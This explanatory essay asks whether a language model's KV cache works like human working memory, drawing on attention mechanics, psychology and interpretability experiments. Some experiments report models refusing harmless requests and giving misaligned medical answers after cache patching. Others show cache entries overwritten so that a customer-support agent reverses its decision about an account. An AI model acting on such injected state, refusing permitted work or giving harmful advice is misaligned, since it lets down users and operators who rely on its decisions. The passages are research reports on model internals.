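# Is the key-value cache a language model's working memory?

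## What is the KV cache, and why is it called working memory?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer's central operation, attention, lets the computation at each token use information from the tokens before it. To do this quickly, the software that runs the model stores two vectors (ordered lists of numbers), called a key and a value, for every processed token at each attention layer. This store is the key-value cache, or KV cache.

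Engineers and researchers often call the KV cache the model's working memory. The term comes from psychology, where it means the limited capacity to hold information briefly and work on it, as a person does when adding two prices without pen or paper. The comparison is attractive because a model's trained weights resemble long-term knowledge, while the cache holds what is particular to the present conversation. But the term also implies that a model should lose information when the cache is full, be able to drop what no longer matters, and be able to work on what it holds without writing anything down. None of this follows from the fact that a cache stores vectors, so each property needs to be checked separately, which requires a fairly exact picture of both the cache and working memory.

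### One token in an attention layer

A transformer first looks up a vector for each token in a fixed table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from it and adds that update back. This running vector is called the residual stream, and there is one for each token position. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, it is 2,560 numbers long and passes through 34 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

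Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, set out the attention part in a few formulas. Let $h_t$ be the residual vector at position $t$, after rescaling to a standard size. The layer multiplies it by three matrices, which do not change once training is over, to obtain a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t = h_t W_q, \qquad k_t = h_t W_k, \qquad v_t = h_t W_v$$

Most current models also rotate the query and the key by an amount that depends on the token's position, so that word order affects the match. The layer then scores the query against every key up to and including the current one, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

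$$s_{tj} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{s_{ti}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j$$

$d$ is the number of entries in the key. The dot product $q_t \cdot k_j$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, so for vectors of a given magnitude it is largest when they point the same way. The middle formula, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one.

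The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka uses the example of a model that adds the token "fast" to the prompt "Time flies". Suppose, with invented numbers, that $d$ is 4, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 2, and the query for "fast" is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Token | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 / 2 = 0 | 0.09 | (10, 0, 0, 0) |
| flies | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 / 2 = 2 | 0.67 | (0, 10, 0, 0) |
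| fast | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 / 2 = 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10, 10, 0) |

The exponentials of the three scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights. The weighted sum of the values is (0.9, 9.1, 2.4, 0), and "flies" contributes the most to it. The layer multiplies this result by another matrix and adds it to the residual stream at "fast". The layer also appends the key and value of "fast" to the cache, where later tokens can use them.

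Reading from the cache doesn't change it. If a later token had the query (0, 2, 0, 2), "Time" would score 2 and the other two tokens 1 each, so the output would lean towards "Time" even though the cached keys and values were the same. The softmax weights always sum to 1, so for a given query, each additional token reduces the weight on the others. A token can therefore be in the cache and still contribute almost nothing to the output.

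A real layer runs several of these computations in parallel. Each one, called an attention head, scores differently, so one head may give high scores to the previous word while another gives them to an earlier mention of the same name. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end before the final matrix multiplication. In many recent models, including Gemma 3, several query heads share one set of keys and values (grouped-query attention), which makes the cache smaller.

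Each layer also keeps its own keys and values, which hold different information from those at other layers. At the first layer, the key for "flies" depends only on that token and its position. By the tenth, nine rounds of attention have mixed information from "Time" into the residual stream at "flies", so the key and value for "flies" reflect both words.

### Prefill, decoding and the size of the store

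Running a model has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt together and stores the prompt's keys and values at every layer. In decoding, it generates new tokens one by one. Sebastian Raschka explains that if the prompt is "Time flies" and the model selects "fast", the next step needs only "fast" and the cache for "Time flies" as input. Without a cache, the model would have to process all three tokens from the beginning, then four, then five. The earlier keys and values stay valid because each token draws only on the tokens before it.

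The cache stores keys and values but not queries, because a query is used only for the current token, while keys and values are used again for every later token. Even with caching, a full-attention layer must compare each new query with every stored key, so each step takes more work as the text grows.

The memory cost is easy to calculate. For each token, the cache holds two vectors (a key and a value) for each key-value head in each layer:

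$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

Qasim and colleagues calculate the cache size for Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, 4 key-value heads of 256 numbers each, and 2 bytes per number. They get 2 × 34 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 139,264 bytes, or 136 kilobytes, per token. A page of 500 English words is roughly 650 tokens, so its cache would take nearly 90 megabytes, while the text itself takes about 3 kilobytes.

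In practice Gemma 3 needs much less than this, because most of its layers do not keep the whole text. A sliding-window layer gives the current token access only to recent ones. An ordinary cache grows in proportion to the text, but *RATTENTION* (2025), a paper on how small such windows can be, points out that a layer with a window of $w$ tokens never needs more than $w + 1$ entries. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pattern of five sliding-window layers, each with a window of 1,024 tokens, for every full layer, which has access to the whole text. In the 4B model, 29 of the 34 layers use sliding windows. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the formula gives 4.25 gigabytes if every layer keeps every token. With the windows, the five full layers need 640 megabytes and the other 29 need 116, for a total of 756 megabytes, a little over a sixth as much.

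The saving appears to do little harm to prediction. In tests on 2-billion-parameter models, Google DeepMind found that a cache for 32,000 tokens added 60% to the memory of a model with full attention in every layer, but less than 15% with three windowed layers for each full one. Changing this ratio or shortening the window hardly affected how well the models predicted unseen text. The newer Gemma 4 31B still combines the two kinds of layer, with 1,024-token windows in 50 of its 60 layers, according to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026). The caches of the other ten layers take up 2.5 gigabytes for one request of 32,000 tokens and keep growing as tokens are added, while those of the 50 windowed layers, by the same formula, stop at about 0.8 gigabytes.

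In a full-attention layer, the KV cache has no fixed capacity. The layer adds an entry for every token until the hardware runs out of memory or the text exceeds the context window, the longest text the model can process. Gemma 3 4B has a context window of 128,000 tokens, and Google DeepMind reports that performance falls rapidly beyond that length. Some other designs replace the growing cache with a fixed-size store.

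### Working memory in psychology

In *Working Memory*, the psychologist Alan Baddeley (2012) reserves "short-term memory" for simple temporary storage. He uses "working memory" for a limited-capacity system that provides both the temporary storage and the manipulation that a wide range of mental activities require. This distinction is the most important one for judging the KV cache, since something can be a short-term memory without being a working memory.

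The distinction arose because some patients with brain damage didn't fit the leading model of the late 1960s. In that model, by Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin, a single short-term store passed information to long-term memory and also served reasoning and decision making. People with a severely impaired short-term store should therefore have struggled with nearly everything. But Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described patients who could repeat back only about two digits, yet one was an efficient secretary and another managed a shop and a household.

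Patients like these were rare, so Baddeley and Graham Hitch set out to produce the deficit artificially in students. The students heard sequences of up to eight digits and had to repeat them while they solved reasoning problems, followed prose or learned lists of words. In the reasoning task, response times rose by about 50% at the heaviest load, but the error rate stayed at around 5%. If all thinking ran through one small store, eight digits would have filled it and performance would have collapsed. Baddeley (2021) recalls in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* that the result was a surprise. It led the two psychologists to abandon the idea of a single store, and they chose the name "working memory" to emphasize what the system does over how much it holds.

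Baddeley and Hitch's 1974 model has three components. The central executive controls attention. The phonological loop holds speech and sound, which a person can refresh by silent repetition. The visuospatial sketchpad holds images and locations. In 2000 Baddeley added the episodic buffer, which combines material from different senses and from long-term memory into single representations. Critics have complained that the central executive is little more than a name for a small person inside the head. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, accept that the central executive's nature is the main open problem, but they resist proposals to drop it from the model.

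How well a person remembers an item in working memory depends on what else is in it. In an early experiment, Baddeley asked people to recall sequences that were always five words long. They got about 80% of the sequences right when the words sounded different, like "pit, day, cow, pen, sup", but only 10% when the words sounded alike, like "man, mat, can, map, cat". Similarity of meaning made only a small difference: people got 65% right when the words had similar meanings and 71% when they didn't. Psychologists disagree about whether people forget over a few seconds because the memory trace fades or because similar items interfere with each other. Hitch and colleagues first held that the trace fades in about two seconds without rehearsal, but they now consider the question unresolved.

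The best-known estimate of working memory capacity comes from the American psychologist Nelson Cowan, who put it at about four chunks. A chunk is a group of elements that a person treats as one unit, such as a familiar abbreviation. *The Magical Mystery Four* gives the range as three to five meaningful items for young adults. These figures replaced George Miller's older estimate of seven, plus or minus two. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes growing agreement that the scarce resource is attention, but continuing disagreement about how to define and measure it. Baddeley, for example, attributes the limits to several specialised stores.

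Cowan's theory also differs from Baddeley's in having no separate buffers. Working memory is the currently active part of long-term memory, together with a narrow focus of attention on a small amount of that material. The focus can shift from moment to moment, as *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* explains. Brian McElree has argued that the focus holds only a single chunk. Oberauer, in *The focus of attention in working memory*, combines the two positions in a scheme with three states: a large activated portion of long-term memory, a region of direct access that holds about four chunks and the relations between them, and the focus of attention. On accounts of this kind, a person has much more available than they can use at a given instant. These accounts fit a transformer better than a simple four-slot store does, because a transformer also has a great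 deal available in its cache and weights only some of it heavily at each step.

These are all theories of what working memory does. How the brain holds the information is a separate question. The traditional answer is that certain neurons keep firing for as long as the item is in mind. Stokes (2015), in *'Activity-silent' working memory in prefrontal cortex*, argues that the brain can hold an item after the firing stops. On this account, neurons fire when an item arrives, and the firing briefly changes the strength of the connections between them. The item survives as a temporary pattern of connections, with a time window of about two seconds in the original computational model. New input brings the item out again because the altered network responds differently from an unaltered one. Stokes compares this to sonar, in which the echo of a simple pulse reveals the shape of something unseen.

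The evidence for this proposal is suggestive but indirect. In one experiment that Stokes reviews, monkeys had to remember a target's location while attending to a different place for part of the delay. Firing specific to the remembered location disappeared while they attended elsewhere, even on trials where they later responded correctly, and returned afterward. In another experiment, an irrelevant stimulus during the delay produced a response in the prefrontal cortex that differed according to what the animal was remembering. The connections are much harder to measure directly, because only 1 or 2% of recorded pairs of neurons have a measurable link. In humans, *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* found activity that vanished and reappeared during the delay even when people had consciously seen the target. Persistent firing is still the dominant model,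 according to *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*.

Of all the proposals about human memory, the activity-silent one is closest to how a KV cache works. Stored keys and values affect the output only when a layer scores a new query against them, much as the silent trace shows up only in the response to new input. But the synaptic trace fades within seconds, while a cached vector stays the same until the software deletes it. Stokes also describes goal neglect, in which some people fail to follow a rule during a task but can still recite it accurately at the end, so at least in people, holding information is different from using it.

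### Who uses the comparison, and for what

Many writers on language models use the phrase "working memory", but they disagree more about what it refers to. Some mean the cache. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory mechanisms, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the cache "a form of working memory by default" because it lets the model attend to earlier context without recomputing it. They say it becomes long-term memory only if someone saves it and reuses it in later sessions. Engineering tutorials tend to be more casual. OpenCV, which maintains computer vision software, calls the cache "the model's short-term memory" in its guide to Gemma 3. On Baddeley's definitions, this is a weaker claim than calling it working memory.

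Others use "working memory" to mean the context window. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey comparing neuroscience and AI, treats the window as the core carrier of working memory and the cache as the machine's way of implementing it. The two are easy to confuse because they cover the same tokens, but the window is a stretch of text that a person can read, while the cache is a set of vectors that one particular model has computed from that text.

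In *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call attention itself a "content-addressable working memory" bounded by the context window. Content-addressable means that the model retrieves information by matching queries to keys, not by looking up a numbered location. They classify the cache as implicit, short-term memory. It is implicit because the architecture fixes how the model reads it, and because it has no separate controls for looking up or updating an entry. Safety researchers have extended the comparison to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and can then read back. Han and colleagues come close to this use when they list short-lived intermediate reasoning under working memory.

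"Working memory" can also describe a model's behaviour alone, without referring to any component. Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, define a model's working memory as an emergent ability to selectively maintain and manipulate information for ongoing cognitive processes. By this definition, we find out whether a model has working memory by testing it, and a model could fail the test even if its cache worked perfectly.

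The surveys use the comparison as a classification. Han and colleagues say that such terms are design vocabulary, not evidence that a language model's memory is equivalent to human memory, and they warn against mistaking a cache for durable memory. Their caution is sensible, but the terms still shape what people expect.

### What the comparison implies

Hitch and colleagues cite an analysis that found five features common to all the main theories of working memory: it has limited capacity, combines processing with storage, relies centrally on attention, quickly loses unattended information, and is both helped and hindered by long-term memory. We can use these features, along with the everyday idea of holding something in mind, to derive five properties that a KV cache should have if it is to be called working memory.

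The first is temporary holding. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* says human short-term memory lasts about 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal. Cache entries are also temporary, but they do not weaken with time. They are normally deleted when the session ends, or earlier if they fall outside a window.

Limited capacity is harder to compare because a person's four chunks and a model's 128,000 tokens are in different units. It would be fairer to compare how many separate items each can use correctly at once, regardless of how many it stores.

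People can also update working memory selectively, replacing one item while keeping the rest, and can prioritise some items over others. In experiments that Hitch and colleagues describe, participants saw a series of coloured shapes and learned that remembering the one at a particular position would earn a larger reward. They remembered that item better and the others worse, while the total amount they remembered stayed the same. A standard cache adds an entry for every token and leaves the old entries unchanged, so any selection has to happen when the model reads from the cache.

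In Baddeley's definition, working memory differs from short-term memory in that its contents can be manipulated. A person doing mental arithmetic, for example, carries a digit and holds on to the partial result. A transformer computes in the residual stream of the current token, and the result can enter the cache only as part of a new entry. It is not obvious whether this counts as manipulating the contents of memory or only using them.

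Finally, working memory is private. Nobody can inspect another person's phonological loop, so people share what they are holding in mind by speaking, writing or pointing. A cache is an array of numbers that an engineer can copy to another machine, but a different model cannot ordinarily use the copy as it stands. Sebastian Raschka notes that serving systems can reuse a cache for a shared prompt only when the model, the division into tokens, the positions and the preceding tokens all match.

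## Does the cache hold anything that the text does not?

If every layer keeps every token, Gemma 3 4B's cache for a page of English is about 30,000 times as large as the page. In one sense the cache still contains nothing new, because anyone who has the text and the model's weights can delete it and compute it again. But it does store results that the model would otherwise have to work out from the text. Experiments with altered caches suggest that when a model has to combine two pieces of text and answer straight away, it relies mostly on these stored results and much less on the entries for the words the results came from.

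### Deleting the cache and rebuilding it

The cache is arguably redundant because the text and the model's weights together determine all of it. The first layer's keys and values depend only on the tokens and their positions, and each higher layer uses only what the layer below has computed from the text up to that point. None of these computations is random. *Knowledge Packs* (2026), which proposes giving a model facts as ready-made cache entries, presents this argument as a short proof by induction. Chance enters only when the software picks the next token from the model's predictions, and that token then becomes part of the text.

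*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) concludes that a model that loads a saved cache for a document and then processes a question will give the same answer as one that processes both from scratch. This holds under greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

Qasim and colleagues tested the argument on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens in reply to a request to explain why the sky is blue, once with its cache and once without. All 30 tokens matched in all six models, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. The test is small, but if the argument is right, the outputs should match for any text, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows the equations.

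The rebuilding must follow the same rules as the original computation. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage, five of the six models scored exactly the same with rebuilt keys and values. Gemma 3 4B fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing. Qasim and colleagues attribute the drop to their layer-by-layer code, which ignored the special way Gemma's sliding-window layers handle positions and access. The text and weights still determine Gemma's cache, but this code did not compute it correctly.

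Rounding can also make runs with and without a cache differ. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the two kinds of run add in different orders. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared them on three models. The choice of token differed about 1% of the time with 16-bit numbers and never with 32-bit numbers. In a larger 16-bit experiment, the paper reports different text in all 31,500 pairs of runs, with predictions roughly a hundred times further apart than in the smaller one. Rounding is unlikely to cause gaps that large. An error in the comparison seems more likely, especially since most of the differences began at the first generated token, even though the paper also reports that prefill left both runs in identical states.

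### Would one saved vector per token be enough?

Qasim and colleagues go further and propose saving one residual vector per token, then computing every layer's keys and values from it when they are needed. For Gemma 3 4B this would take 5 kilobytes per token instead of 136. By their own formulas, this can't work as described, because each layer computes its keys and values from the residual vector that enters that layer, and this vector is different at every layer. If the software has saved only the vectors that enter layer 20, the model can compute everything from layer 20 upward. But a new token starts at layer 1, and processing it through layers 1 to 19 requires the earlier tokens' keys and values at those layers. A transformer has no operation that runs a layer backwards to recover them.

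The paper's supporting experiment doesn't address this problem. Qasim and colleagues ran a model on "What language is spoken in France?" and, at a chosen layer, replaced its residual vectors with those from "What is the capital of Australia?". As expected, the model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they chose, because from that layer on it performed the same computation as for the Australian question. The model needs the lower layers only when it processes the next token.

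There are two ways to repair the scheme, but neither keeps the saving. The software could save the vector at every layer, but for Gemma 3 4B that takes 34 × 5,120 = 174,080 bytes per token, more than the 139,264 bytes of the keys and values themselves. Or it could save only the vector that enters the first layer. The model can compute everything else from that vector, but it is just the token's entry in the model's fixed table, so saving it amounts to saving the text in a bulkier form and running the whole model again. The paper's prototype did recompute everything. Its results therefore support the claim that the text and weights make the cache redundant, but they don't show that one vector from partway through the model would be enough.

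A single vector can still identify the whole text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never give a transformer the same final vector at the last token. For any two prompts, the difference between their vectors is a smooth (specifically, real-analytic) function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly small set of weight settings. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one setting that gives the prompts different vectors, and shows that ordinary training doesn't move the weights into that small set. In billions of comparisons on six models, the team found no two prompts with the same vector.

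They also built an algorithm that recovers the text from the vectors at one layer, provided it has them for every position. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one produces the observed vector. In most current models, the text is even easier to recover from the cache's first-layer values. These are not rotated for position, so each depends only on its token, and an engineer could identify the token by comparing the value with that of every token in the vocabulary.

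So one late vector determines the text, and the text determines the whole cache. But recovering the layer-1 keys from that vector would require working out the text and then running the model on it. A vector can contain the information in this sense and still be useless to a model that has to produce the next token immediately.

### Information and finished work

Classical information theory ignores the cost of computing. In that theory, an encrypted message contains full information about an enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them, and decrypting it adds nothing. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses this example to argue for measuring information by how well a predictor with limited abilities can do when given the data. By this measure, decryption creates usable information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to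 Epiplexity*, make a similar case about learning. They point out that mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without any outside information, although the classical measures imply that this adds essentially nothing.

A transformer is a limited predictor of this kind because it has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token. If the right action depends on a rule in one part of the text and a customer's status in another, a conclusion already stored in the cache would mean the model doesn't have to combine them at the final token. The redundancy argument is compatible with models storing such conclusions, but it doesn't show that they do. Researchers have to test this by changing parts of the cache and seeing what the model does.

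### A rule, a changeable field and a decision

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, did this with prompts in which a policy rule and a changeable field determine the right action. In the simplest case, the rule permits cancelling an order only if its status is "pending", so changing the status to "shipped" changes the right action from cancelling to refusing.

A longer version casts the model as a customer-support agent. Near the top, a field gives the customer's account role as "verified_admin". Under the next rule, the agent must carry out requests from verified admins as normal but escalate any request from a suspended user. Thirty irrelevant rules follow, then a list of tools, a request for a refund and an instruction to name the next tool call. The prompt is about 958 tokens long, and the field's value is two of them.

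The field comes before the rule, so its own keys and values cannot reflect what the rule says about it. Some later token has to combine the two. The last token could do this when the model makes its decision, or tokens in between could have done it already and stored the result. Li separated these possibilities by building caches in which some entries came from a prompt with the old field value and others from a prompt with the new one. The measure is decision recovery:

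$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{mixed}} - m_{\text{old}}}{m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the model favours the new action over the old one. Recovery is 0 if the model favours the old action as strongly with a mixed cache as with an entirely old one, and 1 if it favours the new action as strongly as with an entirely new cache.

| Field's entries | Entries after the field | Recovery of the new decision |
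|---|---|---|
| old | old | 0, by definition |
| new | old | −0.03 (Llama 3.1 8B), 0.005 (Gemma 2 9B), 0.14 (Mistral 7B) |
| new | new | 1.0 |
| old | new | 0.98 to 1.02 (five models) |

The 1.0 was guaranteed, because entries before the field don't depend on it, so a cache with a new field and new entries after it is the same as one built from the new prompt. The informative result is in the row above, where the field's entries were refreshed but everything after them was left alone. The models still acted on the old value almost as if nothing had changed. Li concludes that the field's own entries drive under 1% of the decision, which fits Llama and Gemma but not Mistral, where the figure is 14%.

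The last row reverses the experiment by keeping the field's original value but taking the later entries from a prompt with the opposite conclusion. All five models followed the later entries, even though the original field was still in the cache. Li calls this injecting a false note, where a note is a conclusion about earlier text that the model has stored in the keys and values of later tokens.

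### Copies or conclusions?

These results would also make sense if the later tokens held only copies of the field, which the model looked up at the end to apply the rule. To test this, Li kept the field the same and rewrote the rule to name one account role whose requests the agent must escalate, letting all others through. Changing the named role, a single token, reverses the right action. When Li moved the entries after the changed word from one prompt's cache to the other's, the decision reversed completely, with a recovery of 0.998 to 1.009 on three models. Moving only the entry for the changed word had almost no effect (−0.007 to 0.007). The later entries must therefore contain something besides the field.

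Another of Li's measurements suggests that the model had already compared the field with the role named in the rule at the later tokens, rather than just copying both there and combining them at the last token. Li used all four combinations of two field values and two named roles, so that the right action depended on whether the two matched. The test used a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a direction in a set of vectors along which two cases separate. Neither word predicts the action by itself, so the probe would ordinarily fail if the later tokens held only separate copies of the two words, but it succeeded.

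The probe also shows when the conclusion formed. During prefill, a model processes all positions at one layer before it moves to the next, so "earlier" means at a lower layer. In Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the conclusion became detectable at the later tokens between 31% and 39% of the way up the model. The answer at the last token became settled only at 73% to 77%, about twelve layers higher. In Gemma 2 and Mistral, both points were at lower layers but in the same order.

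In at least some models, the notes are concentrated in a few positions. Li tested each later position separately, then transplanted the eight with the largest effects together. This recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the new decision on the two Qwen3 models and Llama, while eight randomly chosen positions recovered at most 0.035. In one typical prompt, the important positions were the punctuation at the end of the rule and the words of the final instruction. The final instruction comes after the customer's request and just before the answer, so some of the "finished work" is only a few tokens old when the model uses it.

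The contrast is weaker in Gemma 2 and Mistral, which Li tested on the order-cancelling task. The best eight positions recovered about 0.95, but a random eight recovered about half. In these models, the conclusion seems to be spread over much of the later text.

The most important exception was lookup, where the answer was close to a copy of the field, as when the model only had to report an attribute. In these cases, refreshing the field alone recovered 0.25 to 0.63 of the change. It recovered almost nothing when the model had to follow two steps (−0.012 to 0.006) or when Li rephrased the prompt as ordinary conversation (−0.012 to 0.054). Li therefore limits the claim to conclusions the model has to derive.

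Refreshing the field alone can recover much more than 1%, even for derived conclusions. In a test on Llama 3.1 70B, Li inserted a separately computed cache for a user profile that contained the field. Refreshing only the field recovered 0.55, and also recomputing 16 later tokens raised this to 0.84. Li presents this as the same mechanism. The gain from the later tokens supports that reading, but the larger model must also have taken much of the information directly from the field.

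### Which heads write and read the notes

To find the heads that carry a conclusion from the notes to the answer, Li replaced the output of individual heads at the last token with their output from a prompt with the opposite conclusion. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, one head moved the decision by 0.19, the best five together by 0.59 and the best twelve by 0.78. On the other three models, twelve heads moved it by between 0.72 and 0.82, while twelve random heads had almost no effect. The strongest heads are in late layers and give much of their attention to the positions with the notes, with a weight of 0.46 for the top head in Llama.

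Writing is more spread out. When Li changed the output of the most influential heads at a single note position, the decision moved by only 0.08 to 0.28, probably because many positions hold part of the conclusion. Attention supplied about 60% of the difference between the two conclusions in Llama and over 80% in Gemma 2. In Qwen3 and Mistral, attention and the feed-forward parts contributed about equally.

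In a final test on the four models, Li checked whether anything besides the notes matters. Replacing the notes with ones from a prompt with the opposite conclusion moved the decision by 0.68 to 0.82, while replacing all the other entries after the field moved it by 0.18 to 0.32. The second effect is too large to justify Li's description of everything outside the notes as interchangeable. These experiments on heads also used only 12 prompts per model, all built from templates, and no model larger than 9 billion parameters. The general pattern held in all four model families, which makes a fluke somewhat less likely.

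### Features in cached keys and values

Another way to find out what a cache contains is to break its vectors into parts that a person can interpret. *Unlocking the Address Book* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each vector from a few directions, called features, in a large dictionary. For the model Yi-6B, whose keys have 128 numbers per head, the dictionary has 4,096 features.

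Keys were simpler than values from deep layers. With eight features, the rebuilt key at layer 16 had a cosine similarity of about 0.81 to the original, where 1 means the same direction. Ma and colleagues describe this as recovering over 80% of the key's direction, which makes the match sound closer than it is, because the two vectors are still 36 degrees apart and about a third of the original's squared length is missing. For values, eight features gave a similarity of 0.86 at layer 2 but only 0.66 at layer 30. Reaching 0.86 at layer 30 needed nearly 32 features.

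We would expect this if the lower layers mostly store which token is present and the higher ones store the results of processing it. The features that Ma and colleagues found are also consistent with this. At layer 2, some responded to particular words such as "of" and "Paris". At layer 16, the strongest ones responded to function words and punctuation in both prose and code, and at layer 30 they seemed to respond to meaning.

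The evidence about meaning is thin, though, since it comes from ten test sentences. The main example is the word "bank" in "He sat on the river bank and watched the water" and "He went to the bank to deposit some money". Ma and colleagues say the model separates the two senses, but the clearest features they cite respond to "water" and "money", not to "bank". They label another feature "location and nature" because it responds to "river", but it responds almost as strongly to "went" in the sentence about money.

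In the second sentence, "bank" comes before "deposit" and "money", and an entry cannot reflect later text. The key for "bank" therefore can't record that this is the kind of bank that takes deposits, except as a guess from "He went to the". Only the later tokens can show which kind of bank it is. For the same reason, the conclusions in Li's prompts could be stored only at later tokens.

Even a feature with a clear meaning may not affect what the model does. Li trained a sparse autoencoder on residual vectors from layer 14 of Llama and found two features that each separated the two conclusions perfectly. Setting the best one to its opposite level did not change the decision, but changing ten features together moved it by 0.50, and changing thirty moved it by 0.54. Researchers can use feature analysis to form hypotheses about what a cache holds, but they need an intervention to show that the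 model uses it.

### The same text, stored by a different model

According to the redundancy argument, the text and the weights together determine the cache. Comparing two versions of a model on the same text shows how much depends on the weights. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to show new behaviours, such as always answering in German. They used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. They then had the trained version of each model process a prompt and gave its cache to the original model, which generated the answer.

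When given the trained version's cache, the original model mostly adopted its style. Depending on the training, it answered in German, refused harmless requests or wrote in lowercase (though on one model only about half the time). Harmful tendencies also carried over. After training on bad medical advice, one model gave misaligned answers to 7.2% of test questions, up from none. The original model gave them 4.8% of the time when the trained version supplied the cache for both the prompt and the answer as it grew. New skills, such as extracting data into a structured format, generally did not transfer. Giving the trained version the original model's cache mostly removed the German and the refusals but had less effect on the skills.

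The cache can hold something like a decision about how to respond, which comes from the weights that processed the text and not from the text itself. Loos and Eberle suggest that the cache activates behaviour the original model was already capable of. As in Li's experiments, a few positions mattered most. These were in the system prompt and in the fixed markers that separate the parts of a conversation, and they were the same in every training example. However, the trained models depended less on their own caches when Loos and Eberle used a higher learning rate or trained all the weights.

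### Memo or record?

"Memo of finished work" describes the cache better than "record of the text" when an answer depends on combining facts. Li wrote user profiles in which one line specifies which setting governs a request and another gives that setting's value. Li then computed the cache in separate blocks, none with access to the others, and joined them. With both lines in the same block, Llama 3.1 8B made the same decision as with a normally built cache 76% of the time. With the lines in different blocks, it did so 46% of the time. The text was the same in both cases and the joined cache had entries for every word, but in the second case no entry for the profile had been computed with access to both lines. In a similar test on Mistral 7B, separating two unrelated facts lowered the rate by only 4 percentage points.

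Work the model has already done also seems to help more as the text gets longer. Li placed a user profile either early in the context, with the rest of the conversation after it, or late, just before the question. With a profile of 2,000 tokens, Qwen3 4B did equally well either way. With 16,000 tokens, it did 9 percentage points better when the profile came early, and with 32,000 it did 16 points better. Li attributes this to the model having more later tokens in which to work through an early profile. The comparison doesn't rule out other reasons why the position could matter.

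Along with the notes, the cache still holds the identity of every token in its first layer, and models use the field's own entries when the task is close to copying. They can also go back to those entries after a note has formed. When Li let Qwen3 8B write a chain of thought before answering, refreshing only the field produced the new decision every time, even though the old notes were still in the cache. In one recorded case, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning to reach that decision, compared with 249 when its cache was up to date.

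## Why do models fail memory tests when nothing has been lost?

Cached keys and values do not fade, so if a model with full attention gives a wrong answer about a letter from two lines earlier, it cannot have lost the letter. Language models still fail simple memory tests of this kind, and many of their mistakes resemble human ones. Researchers have proposed that models have a capacity limit like a person's, that their attention is spread too thinly, that they misunderstand the task, or that similar items interfere with the one they need. The best evidence now points to interference, but the step of the computation at which it occurs is less clear.

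### The N-back task

Much of this research uses the N-back task, which dates from the 1950s. A person sees letters one at a time and reports whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In 2-back, the person must keep the last two letters in mind and drop the older one at every step.

| Position | Letter | Letter two back | Correct answer | Earlier occurrence at the wrong distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
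| 1 | b | none | no match | |
| 2 | k | none | no match | |
| 3 | b | b | match | |
| 4 | r | k | no match | |
| 5 | k | b | no match | k, three back |
| 6 | k | r | no match | k, one back |

The letters at positions 5 and 6 repeat earlier letters, but at the wrong distance. Psychologists call such letters lures, and most of people's false alarms are responses to them. Someone who answers "match" at position 5 has remembered the k but not where it was.

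Accuracy is a misleading score for this task. In the usual version only 8 of 24 letters are matches, so a person who always answers "no match" is right two-thirds of the time. Researchers therefore use a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"). It compares the hit rate, which is how often a person answers "match" to a real match, with the false-alarm rate, which is how often they answer "match" to a non-match:

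$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. A person who answers "match" equally often to matches and non-matches has a d′ of 0, regardless of how often they answer "match".

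### A capacity limit, diffuse attention or a misunderstanding?

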